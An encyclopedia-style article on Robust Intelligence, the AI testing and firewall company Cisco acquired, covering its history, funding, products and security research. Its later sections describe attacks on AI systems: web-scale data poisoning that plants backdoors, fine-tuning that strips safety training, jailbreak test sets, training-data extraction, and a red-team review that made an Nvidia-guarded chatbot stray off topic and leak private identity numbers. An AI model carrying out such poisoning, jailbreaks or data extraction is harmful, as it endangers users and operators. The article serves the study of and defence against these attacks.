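# Robust Intelligence, the AI testing and security company bought by Cisco

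## What was Robust Intelligence, and how did it grow?

Robust Intelligence was an American company that sold software for testing AI models and filtering their inputs and outputs. Harvard computer scientist Yaron Singer and his former student Kojin Oshiba founded it in 2019, and the networking equipment maker Cisco bought it in 2024. Most of the customers it named, such as the payments company PayPal, the travel site Expedia and the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine, were large organisations that already relied on AI for routine decisions.

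Robust Intelligence sold two main tools. One ran automated tests to find errors and weaknesses in a model before and after it went into use, a practice known as model validation. The other, which the company called an AI firewall, checked the inputs and outputs of a model in use and flagged or blocked the bad ones.

At first all of this was for predictive models. A predictive model takes in data about a case and returns a number or a category, for instance the chance that a payment is fraudulent. A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. When a spam filter goes wrong, an email lands in the wrong folder. A language model that goes wrong can produce harmful text or give away confidential data, as Harvard Magazine's *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities* explains. (Its author, Olivia Farrar, discloses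 that she worked at Robust Intelligence in 2021 and 2022.)

Developers add guardrails, which are rules or filters meant to keep a language model's behaviour within set limits. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's, and an attacker can hide it in a web page or document that the model reads. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody hostile does. Algorithmic red teaming uses software, often another AI model, to search for those weaknesses.

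### The idea behind the company

Warner's *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI* gives the fullest account of the company's early years. It calls for some care because its publisher, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, was Robust Intelligence's first investor, and the only people Warner quotes about the company are its founders and Singer's wife.

Singer explains the idea there with Google Maps. A machine learning model first predicts how long each stretch of road will take, and an ordinary algorithm then adds up the times and picks the quickest route. The algorithm does find the smallest total, but it doesn't account for errors in the predictions. If the model predicts four minutes for a street that actually takes nine, the algorithm may send drivers down that street because of the mistake. A more thorough search doesn't help and can even hurt, because minimizing the total tends to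 select the streets whose times the model has underestimated.

Singer says he ran into this as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He had started a company, BIDWAVE, that used machine learning to work out how much to pay people for posting advertisements on social media, and the system kept giving wrong answers. Shulman (2021), in *The Israeli Harvard professor who raised $30 million from Tiger Global*, says Singer discovered the problem at Google, where he worked on speeding up model training. Either way, it became his research subject. *Yaron Singer granted tenure*, a notice from Harvard's engineering school, describes his field as the power and limitations of algorithms "whose input is learned from data".

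Errors in the input can be deliberate or accidental. Harvard Magazine's *AI and adversarial attacks* (2019) described the deliberate kind. A classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, in effect draws a line through the possible inputs, and a small change can move a case near the line to the other side. Someone who slightly altered one figure behind a credit score, such as the ratio of debt to total credit, might raise the score significantly. Singer later demonstrated the same thing with bank cheques. According to OODA Loop, a security news site summarising a *Wired* article, his program altered the code on a cheque to confuse a commercial scanning algorithm, which would let a fraudster empty someone else's account.

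Singer gave an example of an accidental failure in Globes' *Robust Intelligence to expand Israel activities after raising $30m*. One client supplied banks with fraud detection models that went wrong when the country of origin was in lower case. Writing "us" instead of "US" was enough to change the result. The records came from several systems, and the format had changed along the way. Robust Intelligence gave much the same account when it announced its funding that month. Neither account includes the client's name or a figure for the losses.

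The same weakness could therefore be a security problem or a quality problem, depending on who caused it. The company talked a good deal about security, but its first customer cared more about quality.

### Founders and first customer

Singer grew up in Tel Aviv, and both his parents and his sister have doctorates in computer science. Oshiba grew up in Tokyo, apart from three years in Montreal, and went to Harvard as an undergraduate, where he got special permission to take Singer's graduate seminar. Warner writes that Singer first noticed Oshiba when Oshiba led a workshop on TensorFlow, Google's open-source machine learning library. The two began to write papers together. At the end of a semester, Singer asked Oshiba to start a company with him, and Oshiba agreed before asking for any details. They had not yet decided what the company would do. Robust Intelligence's web page says Oshiba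 had also been a machine learning engineer at the analytics company QuantCo and had helped to found its Japanese branch.

They came to believe that AI would keep growing exponentially and that it could not grow responsibly without a way to secure it, so AI security would eventually become a market worth billions of dollars. According to Warner, that market did not exist in 2019.

Accounts differ on who founded the company and when. The company's page gives 2019 and lists Singer and Oshiba, and Sequoia Capital's *Robust Intelligence* gives the same year. An August 2024 report in the Israeli business outlet Calcalist, *Cisco to acquire Yaron Singer's Robust Intelligence to enhance AI security*, gives 2021. This is almost certainly a mistake, since Shulman wrote for the same outlet in December 2021 that Singer had founded the company two years earlier. The number of founders is less clear. *Robust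 Intelligence*, an entry in the start-up database Seedtable, adds Alexander Rilee and Eric Balkanski. Balkanski had worked with Singer on optimisation algorithms, and Globes wrote in 2021 that Singer founded the company with Harvard students who had published with him. The founding group may well have been larger than the two people the company named.

Towards the end of 2019 Singer put together a pilot for JPMorgan Chase that exposed weaknesses in the bank's use of predictive AI. The bank turned him down after one of its engineers concluded that it had no current need for such a product. Around the same time he went to San Francisco to see investors, including Bill Coughran, a Sequoia partner and former vice-president of engineering at Google. Coughran invested and introduced Singer to JPMorgan Chase's head of AI and quantum security, who thought the need would arrive sooner than most people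 expected and told Singer in February 2020 that he would have the budget to begin in six months. Pandemic shutdowns began a month later.

Robust Intelligence made its first sale in September 2020, to Expedia, after an unsolicited message on LinkedIn. The company had no product yet, only a mock-up that the team had made in Figma, a design tool, to look like a working program. Warner writes that Expedia was willing to go ahead anyway because nothing else like it was on the market. Expedia's vice-president of data science had many researchers with doctorates but little coding expertise, and he wanted help finding faults in the models they built. Those models predicted, for example, whether a customer would buy a hotel stay or flight at a given price.

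Expedia supplied some sample data, enough to test the technology but too little to get it working at scale. The founders hoped contract negotiations would go slowly so that the engineers could catch up with the mock-up. Three months before the planned delivery, seven of the twelve staff left, discouraged that a year and a half of work had brought in only one customer. Singer and Oshiba met to decide whether to give the investors their money back. They carried on with five people and, Warner writes, delivered on time.

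That single customer is hard to reconcile with the company's own claims in 2020. When it announced its existence that year, Global Venturing reported that it had 15 staff and 10 clients and planned to double its headcount. The ten may have included unpaid trials, or pilots like the one at JPMorgan Chase, but neither account makes this clear. The lower number is less flattering, which makes it more believable, but it also makes for a better comeback story. Warner is imprecise on other points too. She writes that Singer turned to business after he had secured tenure, but Harvard approved his tenure only in 2020, after the company was founded. She also describes the market of 2020 as besieged by high interest rates, when American rates were close to zero for most of the year.

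The company recovered quickly. By December 2021, Shulman counted about 50 developers at its San Francisco headquarters. If Warner's figure of five is also right, the staff had grown about tenfold in roughly a year.

### Customers and government work

Warner writes that JPMorgan Chase came back after the worst of the pandemic, followed by Deloitte, the software company Intuit and the US government. SiliconANGLE's *Tiger Global leads $30M round for AI reliability startup Robust Intelligence* (2021) also lists PayPal and the German engineering group Bosch as clients. Shulman and Globes both add Tokio Marine and put the total at dozens of clients, in wording so similar that they were probably working from the same press release. Globes also makes the much stronger claim that there were dozens of clients from the Fortune 500 and Fortune 100 lists, which the other reports don't repeat. By the time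 of the sale to Cisco, the company was listing JPMorgan Chase, IBM, Expedia and Deloitte as clients, according to Kovacs in *Cisco to Acquire AI Security Firm Robust Intelligence*.

All of these lists originally came from the company or its investor. None includes how much a customer paid or how many models it protected, so a bank that ran one trial would be listed the same way as a bank that ran the software everywhere.

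The U.S. Department of Defense's *Contracts For Mar. 18, 2022* (2022) lists Robust Intelligence as one of 23 companies on an Air Force contract with a ceiling of $950 million. The contract supported Joint All Domain Command and Control, a programme for operating forces on land, at sea, in the air and elsewhere as a single system, and the department expected the work to finish by May 2025. It was an "indefinite-delivery/indefinite-quantity" contract, in which the buyer sets the terms and a maximum in advance and may place orders later. The 23 companies had therefore won the right to compete for those orders.

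Robust Intelligence (2022) opened its announcement with "our" contract "for up to $950,000,000", which a hurried reader could easily mistake for the company's own income, though the next paragraph describes the arrangement correctly. Neither document mentions any order that Robust Intelligence received, so the contract is good evidence that the Air Force considered the company a qualified supplier, but not evidence of revenue.

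Robust Intelligence had other links to the American government. Globes reports that Singer's team had an early research grant from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. On a page for job applicants, the company listed In-Q-Tel among its backers. In-Q-Tel is an investment organisation that finds commercial technology for the US intelligence agencies and helps companies adapt it to the agencies' needs.

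### Funding

Robust Intelligence announced three rounds of investment. Start-ups usually call their first round the seed round and letter the later ones from A onwards.

| Round | Amount | Date | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | $3 million | 2019 | Sequoia Capital |
| Series A | $11 million | March 2020 | Sequoia Capital |
| Series B | $30 million | December 2021 | Tiger Global |

The funding rounds add up to $44 million, the same total the company gave in 2022. Two smaller venture firms, Engineering Capital and Harpoon, invested in the early rounds and again in the Series B. Shulman writes that Sequoia and Tiger Global led the last round together, but the company's announcement names only Tiger Global as leader and lists Sequoia among the existing investors who took part. The date of the seed round is less clear. Seedtable dates it to March 2019, but Warner writes that Singer met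 Coughran, his first investor, near the end of that year.

Some sources give other totals. In 2020 the company announced its seed and Series A funding together, as $14 million. Seedtable records that $14 million as the Series A alone and lists the $3 million seed round separately, so its total of $47 million counts the seed money twice. Elsewhere on the same page, it gives the total as $30 million over three rounds, which is the amount of the Series B alone. Globes gives $45 million, possibly from rounding, and calls the December 2021 round a Series A.

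Cisco was already a shareholder in Robust Intelligence when it announced in August 2024 that it would buy the company. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024) says that Cisco had invested "a couple of years ago" through its venture arm, and Cisco Investments' *Robust Intelligence* lists the start-up in the arm's portfolio. The reports of the purchase don't give the size of the stake. Kovacs treats it as separate from the $44 million of announced rounds, which would mean that the company raised somewhat more than that in total. Calcalist gave an estimate of over $200 million for the company's value at its last round.

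### January 2023

Until the start of 2023, nearly everything Robust Intelligence had built was for predictive models. That January, Warner writes, the company was close to signing a seven-figure, multi-year contract with a leading consulting and systems integration firm, which she does not name. Then the firm's managing director for AI called. The firm's chief executive had just returned from the World Economic Forum in Davos, where the talk was all about large language models (ChatGPT had come out about two months earlier), and was worried that Robust Intelligence's products were no longer relevant.

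The problem went beyond one contract. Singer says all the customers were on hold. They didn't intend to spend more on AI that wasn't generative, and they didn't yet know what they would build instead. The company's products still worked as they had in December, but it couldn't simply use them to test generative models. One can check a prediction about a hotel booking against whether the customer eventually books. A paragraph of text usually has no single right answer, and it can do harm in ways that a wrong probability can't, for instance by including someone's medical records.

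Singer proposed that a team of two engineers under Oshiba build a working firewall for generative AI within six weeks. The company would then release a new version every six weeks, each with more test cases and protections, and move more staff onto the work over time. Warner doesn't say outright whether the first version met its deadline. She does say that within six months the whole company was working on guardrails for language models, so the side project had replaced the main business by then.

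The first paying customer for the new product was a Fortune 100 company that Singer met at a Cisco conference, where the organisers had invited his company to speak. It signed up for a pilot, which revealed major vulnerabilities in its system, and immediately extended its contract. The pilot also showed that fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular use, exposed the model to new security risks. Many companies were fine-tuning models in the hope of better accuracy and lower costs.

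In August 2024, Calcalist described the same period simply as good fortune. It reported that the company had been a little ahead of its time until ChatGPT and Google's Bard started making embarrassing mistakes in public. Singer then found it much easier to explain to customers what could go wrong, the paper said, and demand surged. Both this account and Warner's could be true if the bad stretch lasted a few months and the good one followed. Neither gives revenue or customer numbers for 2023, so it is hard to say how large the recovery was. Warner writes that by the summer of 2024, Singer had three other offers besides Cisco's.

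## How did its model tests and AI firewall work?

Robust Intelligence's first product, the Robust Intelligence Model Engine (RIME), tested and protected predictive models like those of Expedia, its first customer. The company's *Product Overview* describes three stages. During development, AI stress testing ran a fixed set of automated tests on a model, each for one kind of failure. Once the model was in use, the AI firewall checked every new row of data before the model made a prediction from it. After the prediction, continuous testing raised an alert if the data had changed or the model was getting worse.

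Data scientists usually judge a model by its score on clean data that they kept back from training. Once the model is deployed in a business, though, other people's software supplies its data, and the model's builders may not know when somebody changes a format or a new kind of customer appears. Such changes often make the model's answers worse without causing a crash.

### Stress testing

RIME needed two sets of data, a reference set and an evaluation set. In later documentation, Robust Intelligence described the reference set as clean training data and the evaluation set as held-out data similar to what the model would receive in use. Customers could add the right answers (labels), the model's predictions, or access to the model itself. RIME treated the model as a black box, sending it inputs and checking the outputs, so it didn't matter what software the customer had used to build it.

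RIME could run fewer tests when it had less information. Without labels, many tests measured how much the model's predictions changed instead of how much its accuracy fell. This is a weaker measure because a prediction can change for a good reason.

Robust Intelligence's *RIME v11 Release Note* sorts the tests into four categories: abnormal input, distribution shift, data cleanliness and model behaviour.

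Abnormal input tests checked for values that shouldn't be there. RIME's capitalization test, for example, gave a warning if a country code that was "USA" in the reference set appeared as "uSa", or if the model did worse on such rows. The lower-case "us" that broke a client's fraud models was the same kind of fault.

Distribution shift means a change between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Several of RIME's tests measured it with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of rows that have each value:

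$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of rows with value $i$ in the reference set and $q_i$ is the share in the new data. The PSI is zero if nothing has changed. Robust Intelligence's *Tests* gives the example of a column that records whether a visitor has logged in. The two values appear 100 and 200 times in the reference set, then 25 and 150 times in the new data, so the share of the first value falls from 33% to 14%. The formula gives a PSI of 0.209, though the documentation prints 0.201, which may be a slip. Both figures are over the example's threshold of 0.1, so the test fails.

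Data cleanliness tests looked for common errors in the data, such as duplicate rows.

Model behaviour tests compared a model's performance across groups of rows. Robust Intelligence's *AI Stress Tests* prints the result of one such test for a sample model, which seems from its column names to be for payment fraud. The table below shows the result by device type. The last column isn't in the printed result but follows from the other counts.

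| Device | Rows | Accuracy | Fraudulent rows | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile | 947 | 92.9% | 107 | 45 |
| Desktop | 1,504 | 94.6% | 100 | 26 |
| Not recorded | 7,549 | 97.9% | 163 | 3 |

RIME found that the model was least accurate on mobile devices, but still passed it because accuracy there was only 4 points below the overall 96.9%, within the 10-point threshold. But the model caught 42% of the frauds on mobile devices and less than 2% of those with no device recorded. Fraud is rare in that last group, so a model can be right almost every time by always predicting "not fraud". A pass meant only that the model had done well enough on whichever measure the customer chose. RIME also had a test for recall, the share of real cases that a model finds, which would probably have revealed the problem.

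### How RIME scored a test

Each test ended in a pass, a warning, a fail or a skip. A failed test had a severity of low, medium or high, based on thresholds. In one example, the PSI thresholds are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and a result of 0.201 counts as medium.

Severity combined the harm a fault did to the model with how common the fault was. Version 11 of RIME scored the harm from 0 to 10 and called it "model impact". For abnormal inputs, this score had two parts. RIME corrupted some rows itself and measured how much the model's output changed, and it also checked the model's performance on rows that already had the fault. The first part could find a weakness before it caused problems in practice. In the sample results, nine rows contain an operating system version that isn't in the reference set, and RIME reports a low-severity failure.

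A later version had seven test categories, according to Robust Intelligence's *Test Categories*. The additions included compliance tests, which looked for discrimination, and attacks, which searched for small changes to a row that would change the prediction a lot. One sample attack altered a single field in ten rows. The average prediction moved by 0.006, below the warning threshold of 0.05, so the model passed. Ten rows is very few for a security test, since an attacker needs only one row that works.

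Robust Intelligence also presented its tests as a way to satisfy regulators. Its *RIME model testing* matches them to guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Reserve, and to the EU AI Act. Some of the matches are overstated. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, the people who validate a model should have no stake in the result. The company wrote that its compliance tests fulfilled this, but tests can't make the person who runs them independent. The company also wrote that its full suite met the AI Act's requirement for a risk management system. That requirement covers risks from foreseeable misuse and measures to deal with them, so automated tests could be a useful part of such a system but not all of it.

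### The first AI firewall

When a stress test finished, RIME turned the results into a file of rules for that particular model. Robust Intelligence's *Protecting Your Model with AI Firewall* demonstrates this on a fraud model. The customer downloads the rules, connects them to the model and sends in a row with one count changed to 100,000, which the firewall flags.

The firewall could pass, flag or block a row, or impute (fill in) a replacement value. By default, it flagged suspicious rows and blocked only those that seemed likely to cause an error. Customers could change the response for each rule.

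Robust Intelligence's *RIME v14 Changelog* describes two new features. The firewall scored the overall quality of every row and could correct bad values automatically while the model was running. The aim was to avoid downtime and keep the model's performance steady. Automatic correction carries a risk, especially in fraud detection. A count of 100,000 could be a typing error, but it could also be the best evidence that a payment is fraudulent, and replacing it with an ordinary number would remove that evidence.

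The firewall in the tutorial is more modest than the one Robust Intelligence described in an early account of its work, where it called the AI firewall an idea "considered an impossible AI problem until recently". The tutorial's rules cover things like extreme numbers and missing values, which engineers had long checked for in other ways. The company's own list of relevant research includes a paper on Deequ, a tool for automatic data checks. RIME was more distinctive in measuring how much each fault hurt a given model, so a customer could tell which rules were worth having. Rules of this kind can't catch a mistake that looks normal, such as an age of 54 typed instead of 45.

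Here is a made-up example of what such a fault costs. A booking model is right on 90% of clean rows, but on only 72% of rows in which one field is corrupted. If 10% of live rows have the fault, overall accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 90\% + 0.1 \times 72\% = 88.2\%.$$

Accuracy drops by 18 points on the faulty rows but by only 1.8 points overall, which someone watching only the overall figure could easily mistake for noise. If all the faulty rows come from one partner's website, the model is only 72% accurate for that partner's customers. Even a firewall that perfectly repaired every faulty row would raise overall accuracy by only 1.8 points, and bad "corrections" to good rows would reduce that gain.

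### Continuous testing

Continuous testing reran the stress tests on logs of the model's predictions. When performance fell, it also searched for the change in the data that caused the drop. An earlier version of Robust Intelligence's *Product Overview* describes continuous testing as one mode of the firewall. The company later renamed it scheduled stress testing, with runs every hour, day or week.

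Live data often arrives without the right answers. A bank might not learn for weeks that a payment was fraudulent, so it can't calculate its model's accuracy this week. Robust Intelligence's *RIME overview* describes a method, taken from a published paper, that estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. Suppose the model was 90% accurate on the reference set. RIME finds the confidence level that 10% of its predictions on that set fall below. If 18% of live predictions fall below the same level, RIME estimates that live accuracy is 82%. The estimate is reliable only if the model is still less confident when it is wrong. If the model confidently classifies a new kind of fraud as legitimate, the estimate won't fall.

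### The version for language models

When Robust Intelligence turned to language models in 2023, it still tested a model and then built a filter from the results. It needed new tests and a new filter, though, because a sentence has no normal range and an attack can be a polite request in good English. The company called the tests AI Validation and the filter AI Protection.

AI Validation sent thousands of prompts to a model and used the company's own AI to judge the answers. Robust Intelligence's *Identify model vulnerabilities with AI Validation* lists more than 150 categories of failure in four groups:

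- abuse, such as hate speech or malicious code
- privacy, such as leaks of personal data
- integrity, such as made-up facts or answers that are off topic
- availability, such as inputs that overload the system or run up its costs

AI Validation also scanned data and files. Developers often download other people's models, and some of these come as "pickle" files, a Python format that can run hidden code when someone opens the file. A scan could find such a file before anyone used it. After the tests, AI Validation recommended guardrails for the weaknesses it had found and wrote a report for the customer's records. Customers could set it to start automatically whenever they added a model to their catalogue.

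AI Protection was the new AI firewall. *Robust Intelligence AI Firewall*, a guide from the monitoring software company Datadog, describes how it checked users' prompts for prompt injection, personal data and attempts to extract the application's hidden instructions. The firewall then scanned the model's answers for false information, sensitive data and harmful content. Customers could see how many items it had allowed or blocked, and why, but they couldn't tell from those counts how many of the blocked items were really attacks.

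Companies already had web application firewalls to protect their websites, but these can't reliably detect prompt injection or jailbreaks. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (2026) compares this problem to the earlier failure of network firewalls, which let through attacks on websites because the attacks looked like valid web requests. The industry developed web application firewalls in response. AI Protection could work alongside a customer's web application firewall, which then did the blocking.

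One engine supplied both the model tests and the firewall. According to Robust Intelligence's *Securing the AI Transformation*, it combined algorithmic red teaming, including the company's own method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, with a threat intelligence feed of new attacks from open and closed sources. From these the engine generated inputs that made models fail, and the company used those inputs to update its tests and filters. This should help against known attacks and close variants. It's less clear how much it helps against new kinds of attack, although the company advertised protection against those too.

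The third part was a set of mappings from the tests to published standards, including a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, and the security foundation OWASP's list of the top ten risks for language model applications. The mappings let a customer's security team see which tests corresponded to which risks, but they weren't a certificate. Robust Intelligence had helped write the NIST taxonomy and contributed to the OWASP list. It noted on its platform page that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products" under the consortium they both belonged to.

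### Why filtering is hard

A second made-up example shows the main difficulty. An application receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompts | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless prompts | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The filter's recall is 95%, but only 950 of the 10,940 prompts it blocks are attacks. This share, called precision, is under 9%, so the filter blocks more than ten harmless prompts for every attack it stops. For half of the blocked prompts to be attacks, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%. The company could reduce false alarms that much by making the filter less strict, but it would then miss more attacks.

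The 50 missed attacks are more serious than they may seem, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, an attacker who made 14 attempts would have a better than even chance of getting at least one through.

### The company's claims and the independent evidence

Cisco credits Robust Intelligence with "the industry's first AI Firewall", but whether it was first depends on what counts as one. Its firewall for predictive models almost certainly came before 2023, and no earlier product with that name has come to light. For language models, the monitoring company Arthur also claimed to be first, announcing "the first firewall for large language models" on 4 May 2023 (Arthur, 2023). Robust Intelligence had started work on its own language-model firewall early that year, so the two companies may have been only weeks apart.

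The claims about productivity are less well supported. Robust Intelligence said customers could deploy applications "in minutes rather than months, years, or indefinitely". Expedia's vice-president of data science said in a testimonial that the software reduced the time needed to put models into use, but he gave no figure. In slides, Cisco (2025) estimated that each step of testing a model takes between three days and two weeks. These are a seller's estimates of the work involved, and nobody seems to have measured how much of it the software saved.

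Robust Intelligence's *Protect your AI applications with AI Firewall* also gives no figures to support its accuracy claim, "the greatest performance of any guardrail offering." There appear to be no public independent tests of RIME, AI Validation or AI Protection from the company's years as a start-up. After the sale, Pariseau quoted an outside commentator, Mehta, who called the technology unproven and asked for its rates of false positives and false negatives. The request was fair, and Robust Intelligence could have published those rates years earlier.

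The closest evidence of how well the firewall worked is a June 2026 test of Cisco AI Defense, the product Cisco built on the technology. Sendín (2026), in *Inside AI Guardrails*, tested several filters on 80,000 prompts in Dutch for the AI company ML6. Cisco's had the best F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, at 0.845 out of 1. Cisco reports that its filter had a precision of 0.847 and a recall of 0.843, meaning it missed about one attack in six, while another filter in the test found only 33% of the attacks. This is good evidence that Cisco's filter was competitive in 2026, but it doesn't show how well the 2023 version worked.

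Much of the gap between the precision of 0.847 and the 9% in the example above comes from the mix of prompts. Cisco reports false alarm rates of 2.3% to 5.8%, depending on the language, on a test set in which about 14% of prompts were attacks. With the lowest of those rates and the recall from the Dutch test, the filter in the made-up example would stop 843 attacks and block almost 23,000 harmless prompts. It would probably raise fewer false alarms on real traffic, because tests tend to include harmless prompts that look suspicious and most real users don't write such prompts, but a customer would have to measure this on its own traffic to know.

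Other evaluations have found similar problems. Unit 42, the research team of Cisco's competitor Palo Alto Networks, compared the guardrails on several AI platforms. The filters often mistook harmless requests to review code for attacks. Some real attacks got past them through role-play or indirect requests, and when the model then wrote something harmful, the filters on its answers sometimes missed it too. Sendín also found that indirect requests were hard to judge, as were prompts from frustrated users and prompts that were ambiguous across languages.

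The published test scores may be too flattering. Most filters give each prompt a score and block everything above a cutoff. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) reports that evaluations often use a different cutoff for each set of test prompts or don't disclose the cutoff. A customer has to pick a cutoff before the prompts arrive, so it may not get the advertised result. Goehausen and Sousa are promoting their own detector, but their criticism is reasonable and applies to any vendor that publishes a single score.

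## What did its security research find?

In 2023 and 2024, researchers at Robust Intelligence published studies on how AI systems fail under attack, some with universities and other companies. Robust Intelligence and later Cisco used all of these studies in marketing, and often claimed more than the results support.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. It can plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when an input contains something the attacker has chosen. Robust Intelligence summed up its work on the subject on its home page as "Poisoning 0.01% of data used by large models led to backdoors", which differs slightly from what the underlying study found.

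In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get bad data into a large dataset. Most earlier researchers had assumed this was possible and studied the damage it would do. Hyrum Anderson was the only one of the nine authors at Robust Intelligence, and the others worked at Google, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and Nvidia.

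Very large image datasets are often just lists of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the list was made, when the content at an address may have changed. The team calculated that an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of the images in either of the popular datasets LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

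The 0.01% figure is the share of the data that an attacker could have controlled. The evidence that this share is enough to do damage came from earlier papers. Carlini and colleagues ran one test of their own, on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image model on the result. They made the model mislabel a chosen picture in 60% of cases, and made a safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. This kind of attack affects one chosen picture, whereas a backdoor usually affects every input with a trigger. But it is arguably more worrying, because it needed only a fortieth of the share in the company's slogan.

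The team counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned during the study, but didn't poison any public dataset. They checked two of the datasets for signs of earlier attempts and found none. They then warned the maintainers of the ten datasets they had studied. The maintainers of six adopted a check that compares each downloaded file with a digital fingerprint of the original, though it also rejects harmless changes such as a resized picture. The fix had not become standard practice, since three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no fingerprints.

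The company's home page also listed a "Test of Time Award for our work on data poisoning" from ICML, a leading machine learning conference. ICML gave the award in 2022 for a 2012 paper on poisoning support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. Blaine Nelson, one of the paper's three authors, later joined Robust Intelligence, but the paper is seven years older than the company.

### Fine-tuning

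The company's 2023 pilot with a Fortune 100 customer suggested that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training. Its researchers measured the effect in 2024, and Cisco's *Fine-tuning LLMs breaks their safety and security alignment* describes the study. The researchers compared Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, with three variants that Microsoft researchers had trained further on texts about biomedicine, finance and law. They gave each model the same 250 jailbreak prompts from a published test set, and people scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 4.

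The original model gave harmful answers, meaning those that scored above 1, to 4 of the 250 prompts (1.6%). The three variants did so for 66, 67 and 69 prompts (26.4%, 26.8% and 27.6%). The variants' comprehension of the prompts was slightly worse than the original's, so better comprehension doesn't explain the difference.

In its press release, Robust Intelligence (2024) said the variants were "over 22 times more likely" to produce a harmful response. That number is a ratio of odds, where odds are harmful answers divided by harmless ones. The rates of harmful answers differ by a factor of about 17. That factor is also uncertain because the original model gave only four harmful answers, and two more would have reduced it to about 11. The increase in the rate from almost zero to over a quarter is much more reliable.

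It's less clear how far the result applies to other models. The three variants came from one team and one training method, so they are closer to one example than to three. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), had already warned about the problem in January 2024, four months before the company's press release.

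Later research supports the basic finding. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found that guardrails weaken more when the new training data resembles the data used for safety training. Microsoft (2026) warned that small amounts of data can change a model's safety behaviour without making it less useful, so a company that only checks whether its model still does its job may not notice. Precise multiples like 22 may be unreliable, because *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that safety scores vary a surprising amount even after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up.

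The company's researchers said they didn't fully understand the cause. They guessed that safety training makes harmful answers less likely without removing the model's ability to give them, and that further training can make them more likely again. They recommended repeated testing and a separate layer of protection that fine-tuning can't affect. A separate layer makes sense because a filter outside the model stays the same when the model changes. But the study didn't test any filter, so it isn't evidence that one would have stopped the harmful answers.

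### Extracting training data

Language models sometimes memorise parts of their training text. In *Extracting Memorized Training Data via Decomposition* (2024), Su, Vellore and colleagues tested whether two commercial chatbots, which they didn't name, would reproduce 3,723 articles from The New York Times and 1,349 from The Wall Street Journal. Their strictest measure counted a sentence only if it had at least eight words and matched the original exactly, in the right place.

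The first chatbot reproduced at least one such sentence from 73 of the New York Times articles, or 2%, and more than a fifth of the sentences from six. The second reproduced at least one sentence from 11 articles and more than a fifth of the sentences from two. The Wall Street Journal results were lower still, with the first chatbot reproducing at least one sentence from seven articles.

A model could also produce the right sentence by luck. To check for this, the researchers included 900 New York Times articles published after the models' training data ended. In the first round of tests, the first chatbot reproduced exact sentences from 18 of the older articles and none of the newer ones, which is good evidence of memorisation. A looser measure that allowed small differences was much less informative, because it found matches in 23% of the older articles and 18% of the newer ones, which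 the chatbot can't have memorised. The figure of 73 comes from a later, more intensive round, and the paper doesn't report this comparison for that round.

The researchers told the model developers and the newspapers about their findings. Crouse (2025), in *Cisco Talos Researcher Reveals Method That Causes LLMs to Expose Training Data*, reports that the developers acknowledged the submission, but she doesn't mention a fix. Cisco's *Extracting training data from chatbots* calls the results "not conclusive" about what the models were trained on and says that in many cases the chatbots made up text.

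Singer made a bolder claim about this kind of work, telling Warner that his team had discovered that "anyone can actually extract complete articles" from models like ChatGPT. The published study doesn't show this. Even in the final round, which covered only the 146 most promising New York Times articles, the first chatbot reproduced an average of 3.6% of the sentences exactly. Singer may have had in mind unpublished results from the copyright lawsuit that the Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Warner writes that Robust Intelligence accepted an invitation to advise on the case in 2024, but she doesn't say who invited it.

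### The review of NeMo Guardrails

In April 2023 the chip maker Nvidia released NeMo Guardrails, free software that helps developers keep a chatbot on topic and check its answers. Robust Intelligence was building a competing product. On 31 May it published *NeMo Guardrails Early Look* (2023), the first part of a two-part review of version 0.1.0.

The reviewers first tried one of Nvidia's own examples, a chatbot meant to discuss only a US government report on jobs. The restrictions generally held for simple questions, but with some effort the reviewers got the chatbot to talk about the Franco-Prussian War and the plot of the *Back to the Future* films. Its behaviour also changed from one session to the next, and it once refused to answer a question about the jobs report.

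In the second part, Robust Intelligence tested a chatbot that sold phone plans for an imaginary company with 50 plans. The chatbot offered a customer "plan 55", with more data than any of the 50, and Nvidia's fact-checking feature didn't catch the mistake. Robust Intelligence then connected a chatbot to made-up employee records and got it to reveal private identity numbers.

This last failure got the most attention, and made the headline of the Financial Times' *Nvidia's AI software tricked into leaking data* (2023). But NeMo Guardrails had no filter for private data, so the reviewers wrote their own, and they admitted they might have done it badly because they were new to the software. The leak is better evidence that such filters are hard to write than that Nvidia's were faulty. The invented phone plan is fairer evidence against Nvidia, because Nvidia's own feature missed it.

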